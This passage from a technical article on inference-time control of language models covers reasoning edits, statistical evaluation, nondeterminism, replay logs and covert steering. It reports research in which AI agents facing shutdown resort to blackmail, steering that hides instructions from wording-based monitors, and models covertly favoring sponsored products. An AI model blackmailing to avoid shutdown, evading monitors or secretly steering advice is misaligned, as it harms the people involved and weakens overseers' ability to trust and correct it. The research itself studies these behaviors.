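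Adding the vector before the forced word made the model more likely to say it had meant the word, and the model made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Adding the vector after the word, on the follow-up question, had no similar effect. The answer therefore depended on what the activations contained before the word appeared, and the vector is unlikely to have simply pushed the model toward talking favorably about bread.

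Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It peaked slightly past the middle layer, while another introspection task worked best about two-thirds of the way through the model. Lindsey therefore suggests that models have several narrow mechanisms, one of which compares a word with the model's earlier prediction. He calls the overall ability highly unreliable. The experiments used few prompt wordings, and models never encounter injected vectors in training.

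A controller that changes "Cats" to "Lizards" leaves the cache entries for the preceding text unchanged. Those entries still contain whatever led the model to predict "Cats". Backtracking and reinserting "Lizards" doesn't remove them, because they come before the point where the text is cut. It is unknown whether a small model such as Llama 3.1 8B uses this information.

### Editing reasoning to find out what it does

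Researchers often change a sentence in a model's reasoning to test whether it influences the answer. If the answer stays the same, the sentence may not matter, or the model may have ignored an edit that didn't fit.

Explicit detection of altered text seems rare in open reasoning models. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026), Napa, Singh and colleagues altered half of the reasoning texts they gave to four models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Without a warning, the models did no better than chance at telling which texts had been changed. When warned, they did slightly better, but often not significantly, even when the second half of the reasoning was missing. They were about as good at spotting changes in another model's reasoning as in their own. When told that a text contained an extra, irrelevant step, they found it 42.5% to 89.5% of the time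 on one benchmark, but they almost never found a missing or paraphrased step.

An undetected edit can still fail. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied a fictional scenario in which an AI agent faces shutdown and discovers an executive's affair. Some models respond with blackmail. The study inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. These sentences were written by hand, by other models, or by the same model in a different context.

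They compared these with sentences the model produced at the same point, which they obtained by sampling many continuations and keeping those with the intended meaning. In some cases, these resampled sentences eliminated blackmail entirely, while the effects of the other three kinds clustered near zero. The next table shows how the text continued immediately after the insertion, including in a separate test on mathematics problems. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan.

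| Source of sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: new plan | Mathematics: no effect | Mathematics: new plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as the other kinds. In mathematics, it ignored resampled sentences most often, and handwritten ones worked best. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. A general request to recheck a calculation makes sense almost anywhere, and in the letter-writing problem, one such request changed 312 to 624.

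The comparison doesn't prove that low probability makes an edit fail, because resampled sentences are also more specific. "However, that's speculative" responds to a particular claim in the reasoning, whereas "But is that ethical?" could appear anywhere. In a further test, sentences constructed by an agent with access to the model's log probabilities still worked less well than resampled ones. A sentence has to fit the argument at that point, and a high probability doesn't guarantee that it will.

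Deleting a sentence has its own problem, because the model may write the same idea again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore resample repeatedly until the idea stays away. If $A$ is the final action, they measure the idea's importance as

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A \mid \text{idea absent from here on}) \;\|\; p(A \mid \text{sentence present})\,\big]$$

Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four rounds, and their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that formed a plan were harder to remove and mattered more. Macar and colleagues found no evidence that the statements about self-preservation drove the blackmail, although a reader of the original reasoning might have assumed so. They don't rule out a motive that the text doesn't express.

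### Making inserted text fit

Resampling is the most direct way to get text that a model could have written. The developer samples sentences from the insertion point, keeps those with the intended meaning and inserts one of them at random. If no sentence qualifies after hundreds of attempts, the model almost never produces such a sentence there. Inserting one anyway can still be useful for control, but it reveals little about how the model normally reasons.

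When the exact content matters, the developer can write the inserted text in the model's style. Wang and colleagues gave each model five of its own normal replies as examples and had it write the text to be inserted. Detection by Opus 4.5 fell from 34% to 6%, from 35% to 0% and from 9% to 0% for the three insertion places. Resistance fell too, but by less, so text that the model doesn't detect may still fail to steer it.

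Inspecting the raw request also helps, since an interface may not display hidden tags, unusual spacing or tool calls in another model's format. Putting a reminder in a user message avoids the problem, because it isn't presented as the model's own words.

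## Testing an intervention and reporting its use

An inserted sentence or a biased logit can change a model's replies without improving them. To test whether a hook helps, a developer should first define the target behavior precisely enough for someone else to score it, for example "every column name in the query exists in the database". The developer then runs the same inputs through five versions of the system.

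| Version | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Untouched model | The starting point |
| Prompt only | How much a plain instruction achieves |
| Hook that does nothing | Whether the surrounding code changes or slows the output |
| Random intervention of equal size | Whether any disturbance this large has the same effect |
| Real intervention | The effect of the complete hook |

A hook that does nothing should reproduce the untouched model's tokens exactly. If it doesn't, the likely causes are the chat template, the tokenization or the sampler settings. This test can also reveal drawbacks of using hooks, such as the loss of speculative decoding on some servers.

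A random intervention of equal size takes a different form for each hook. For a logit bias, the developer can shuffle the same numbers among the tokens, as An and colleagues did. For an inserted phrase, the developer can insert an irrelevant sentence of the same length, and for a rewind, go back equally often but at random moments. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports such a control for activation steering. A vector associated with hiding instructions made Qwen3-14B mention those instructions less often, while a random vector of the same length made it mention them more often, so the drop came from that particular vector.

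### What to measure

Besides the target behavior, the developer should measure performance on unrelated tasks, refusals of harmless requests, fluency, tokens generated and delay. The token count should include tokens that the controller deleted, because the engine still generated them. The developer should measure delay for the slowest replies as well as the average, since a few requests may account for most of the retries.

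A test of an intervention should resemble its real use. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) evaluated steering vectors on free-form summaries because earlier work had mostly used multiple-choice and toy tasks. A multiple-choice test may depend on a single token, but in a summary, a small disturbance at each position can add up over hundreds of tokens.

### Is a one-point gain real?

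Suppose a hook fixes 30 answers on a test of 1,000 questions and breaks 20. Accuracy rises by one point. The other 950 questions have the same result with and without the hook, so they don't show which version is better. If the hook made no difference to accuracy, each of the 50 changed answers would be as likely to be a fix as a break. McNemar's test measures how far the result departs from an even split:

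$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n_{\text{fixed}} - n_{\text{broken}})^2}{n_{\text{fixed}} + n_{\text{broken}}} = \frac{(30-20)^2}{30+20} = 2$$

Chance alone would produce a value of 2 or more about 16% of the time (p ≈ 0.16), so the gain may well be luck. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 2.4 points. By contrast, Gupta and Kumar reported 80 fixes and 4 breaks, which give a statistic of 69.

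Pairing the results with and without the hook on each question makes the test much more sensitive. If the developer had used two separate sets of 1,000 questions and accuracy was around 80%, the standard error of the difference would have been 1.8 points instead of 0.7. Even with pairing, if the true gain is one point and the hook changes 5% of answers, the developer needs about 3,900 questions for an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level.

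Running 100 questions ten times each reduces the noise from sampling, but the results still depend on the same 100 questions. The developer should therefore average the runs for each question before comparing versions.

### How a good score can mislead

The classifier that guides a controller can't also grade it, since every finished reply has already passed that classifier's check. A different system should do the final grading, and people should check a sample of its decisions.

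Independent graders can disagree too. In *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models*, the share of MiniMax-M2.5's outputs that contained words revealing hidden instructions fell from 43.8% to 21.9% with steering, but a monitor that judged the same outputs by meaning flagged them as often as before. The steering had changed the wording, but the outputs still contained evidence of the instructions. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), a study of how models give advice, counts a label only when two classifiers agree, then repeats the analysis with a more lenient rule and reaches the same main conclusion.

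Tuning on the test questions also inflates scores. Suppose a developer tries 20 thresholds, each of which changes 50 of 1,000 answers at random and has no effect on accuracy on average. If the results are independent, the best threshold will appear to gain 1.3 points on average. The developer should choose settings on one set of questions and compute the final score once on another.

Gains from extra computation can be mistaken for better control. If a rewinding controller generates three times as many tokens as the unmodified model, a fair comparison gives the unmodified model the same number of tokens, perhaps by having it write three replies and taking a majority vote.

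### When the same input gives different outputs

The 50 changed answers may not all be due to the hook. Greedy decoding should give the same text every time, but in September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that Qwen3-235B gave 80 different replies when it answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. All 1,000 completions matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

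The differences start with rounding, because a computer keeps a limited number of digits. It calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1, so the order of additions affects the result. GPU code often changes that order to suit the number of requests in the batch, which means a reply can depend on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times with the same inputs and got identical results, which counts against the usual explanation that the differences arise because GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order.

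This noise can hide a real effect. Suppose the hook fixes 12 answers and breaks 2, and rounding differences flip another 18 in each direction. The developer sees 30 fixes and 20 breaks, with p ≈ 0.16. On a deterministic engine, the developer would see 12 fixes and 2 breaks, with a test statistic of 7.1 and p below 0.01. Running the untouched model twice shows how many answers change without any hook, and this is often the only option with a hosted service.

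Thinking Machines Lab fixes this with GPU code that always adds numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 replies then matched. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang's version. Other users' requests also slow down. In a test described in *LLM-42* (2026), ten ordinary requests produced 845 tokens a second. When a new request required determinism, the whole batch had to use the slower code, and throughput fell to about 415.

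Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoid most of this slowdown in *CoRun*. They observed that most fast GPU code gives the same result wherever a request sits in the batch, as long as the batch size stays fixed, so their system processes each prompt alone and pads the decoding batch to a constant size. One decoding step took 19.4 milliseconds with standard code, 88.4 with code whose results don't depend on batch size, and 32.6 with CoRun.

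CoRun guarantees identical output only if the weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and the way the model is split across GPUs all stay the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the GPUs can alter responses significantly, especially in reasoning models, where a small early difference can lead to a different line of reasoning.

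vLLM has a deterministic mode as well, which the operator turns on with one setting, according to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*. When Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, tested the first version of that code, none of the small models they tried gave batch-independent results on their machines. It's therefore worth running a few prompts both alone and in a full batch before relying on such a mode.

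The order of floating-point additions can depend on whether earlier tokens are already in the KV cache or are processed together with the new ones. A controller that deletes text and recomputes part of it may therefore get slightly different logits the second time, so tests of the controller should include rewinds.

Random numbers also complicate the comparison. At temperatures above 0, a rewind uses extra random draws, which shifts every later draw in the reply. The run with the hook then differs from the control run even where the hook did nothing. Calculating each random number from the seed, the position and the attempt number keeps the two runs aligned.

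A deterministic engine also makes it easy to mistake one reply for the model's typical behavior. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference as a general goal because it hides the model's variability. Fixing the seed makes a comparison repeatable, but the developer needs to repeat it with several seeds to see how much the effect varies.

### A log that allows replay

To repeat a run, someone needs a record of the settings and of everything the controller did. For the question of whether 91 is prime, it could look like this:

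```
model     weights hash, tokenizer, chat template, number format
engine    version, GPU type and count, deterministic mode
sampler   temperature, top-p, seed
control   versions and settings of the controller and checker
input     token IDs of the prompt

pos 0   hook 1   add "Answer:"           source: controller
pos 2   hook 2   allow "yes", "no"       permitted total: 0.50
pos 2   draw     "yes"                   model probability: 0.30
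pos 2   hook 3   reject "yes", back 1    reason: 91 = 7 × 13
pos 2   hook 2   allow "no"              permitted total: 0.20
pos 2   draw     "no"                    model probability: 0.20
end     text     "Answer: no"            stopped by: controller
```

The log should store token IDs as well as text, because the same text can correspond to several token sequences. For a logit change, it should record the rule and its strength, which are enough to recompute the change without a stored number for every vocabulary entry. If the controller queries a database or another outside service, the log should also include the response, because the same query may return a different one later.

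Such a log supports two kinds of replay. The first generates the reply again from the seed, which requires a deterministic engine and the same hardware. The second is easier. It feeds the recorded tokens back through the model and recomputes the logits at each position. Small rounding differences don't matter much in the second kind because they can't change the text.

If the developer keeps only "Answer: no", the record doesn't show how the checker affected the answer. Without the rejected text, the developer can't measure how often the checker rejects good text or how much extra generation the retries required. Anyone who later uses the replies to study or train a model will treat the controller's words as the model's own.

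The discarded text needs protection, however. If a controller deletes private email addresses from replies, its log will still contain them. The operator should limit who can read that part of the log and how long it is kept.

### Why outsiders can't identify hidden steering

Users of a hosted service usually see only the final text. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, proves that this isn't enough to tell a model's learned behavior from a steering policy that runs during inference. Let $P$ be the model's distribution for the next token and $Q$ any other distribution that gives probability only to tokens possible under $P$. A controller can produce $Q$ exactly by changing each logit $u(v)$ to

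$$u'(v) = u(v) + \log\frac{Q(v)}{P(v)}$$

A model with no controller could have learned $Q$ in training. It would give the same outputs with the same probabilities as the controlled model, so no number of samples could distinguish the two. In the example with 91, a user would see "no" 65% of the time with a bias of 2, but couldn't tell whether the model learned to answer that way or the provider added the bias.

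The proof applies to someone who has only the output. Published weights would let an auditor run the model without the provider's software and compare the outputs. Log probabilities can also help. If an interface reports the model's original probability of 0.20 for "no", as vLLM does by default, but "no" appears in 65 of 100 replies, something is changing the distribution before sampling. Camargo distinguishes detecting such a change from finding its source, which could be a hidden prompt, retrieved documents or a different version of the model rather than a hook.

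One-sided advice is poor evidence of a hidden policy, because models often steer advice toward their own opinions. *Advising or Convincing?* found that when replies gave one-sided praise or criticism, five of the six models did not disclose an opinion of their own in 89% to 100% of them. Claude Sonnet disclosed one in 43% of such replies, but its steering was no weaker when it did.

Camargo is particularly concerned about undisclosed advertising, in which a provider makes an assistant slightly more likely to recommend a sponsor's product or mention a competitor's faults. An auditor can look for this by asking the assistant to compare brand A with brand B, reversing the order, and repeating both requests in many wordings. A preference that persists shows that the system favors a brand, but doesn't show why. Camargo presents no evidence that major providers secretly steer logits for commercial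 or political purposes. In tests, however, models often put a company's interests first. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that in 83% of cases Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much.

### A safeguard that users couldn't see

Anthropic briefly used hidden steering for a different purpose in June 2026. In the system card, a safety document released with Claude Fable 5, it described a safeguard against requests for help building frontier language models. The original text, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), listed prompt modification, steering vectors and small changes to the weights as ways to make the model less effective at such work, and said these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic therefore disclosed the policy but did not tell users when it applied to a particular reply.

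Anthropic estimated that the policy would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Critics objected that a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user that it won't. Anthropic soon apologized. It explained that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust enough takes time, according to Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said an invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, which allowed a quick release with few false positives. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the replacement, a safeguard that hands flagged requests to an Opus model. Users see a notice each time this happens.

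The concern about probing is reasonable, since an attacker who learns which requests trigger a safeguard can look for wording that avoids it. But secrecy makes false positives harder to find, because users who get a weakened answer don't know there is anything to report. It can also invalidate research. A benchmark that measures skill at building training systems would have recorded the safeguard's effect as a weakness of the model.

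### Legal duties and proof of what ran

No law that Camargo discusses clearly requires providers to disclose all inference-time steering. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative or deceptive techniques only if they distort people's behavior and meet the law's conditions on harm. A slight shift in wording may affect each person too little to qualify, even if it reaches millions. The EU's Digital Services Act has transparency rules for recommender systems, which choose what people see on online platforms. Camargo treats these rules as a model for future chatbot rules and doesn't argue that they already cover every hook.

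The duty to disclose an intervention is clearest in advertising. The US Federal Trade Commission's guidance on endorsements calls for disclosure when a commercial relationship could affect how consumers understand a recommendation. A provider that takes payment to make a model more likely to name a product would struggle to argue that this guidance doesn't apply, although the details depend on the country and the service.

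Camargo also proposes a way to verify what a provider runs without making it public. Secure hardware would sign a record containing the time and cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints) of the weights, steering policy, sampler settings and serving code. A separate log, which nobody could alter unnoticed, would record every policy change. Independent auditors could read the policy and check that its hash matches that of the policy in use, while the public, including potential attackers, would see only the hash. The signature would prove which policy ran, but the auditors would still have to judge whether it was fair or lawful.
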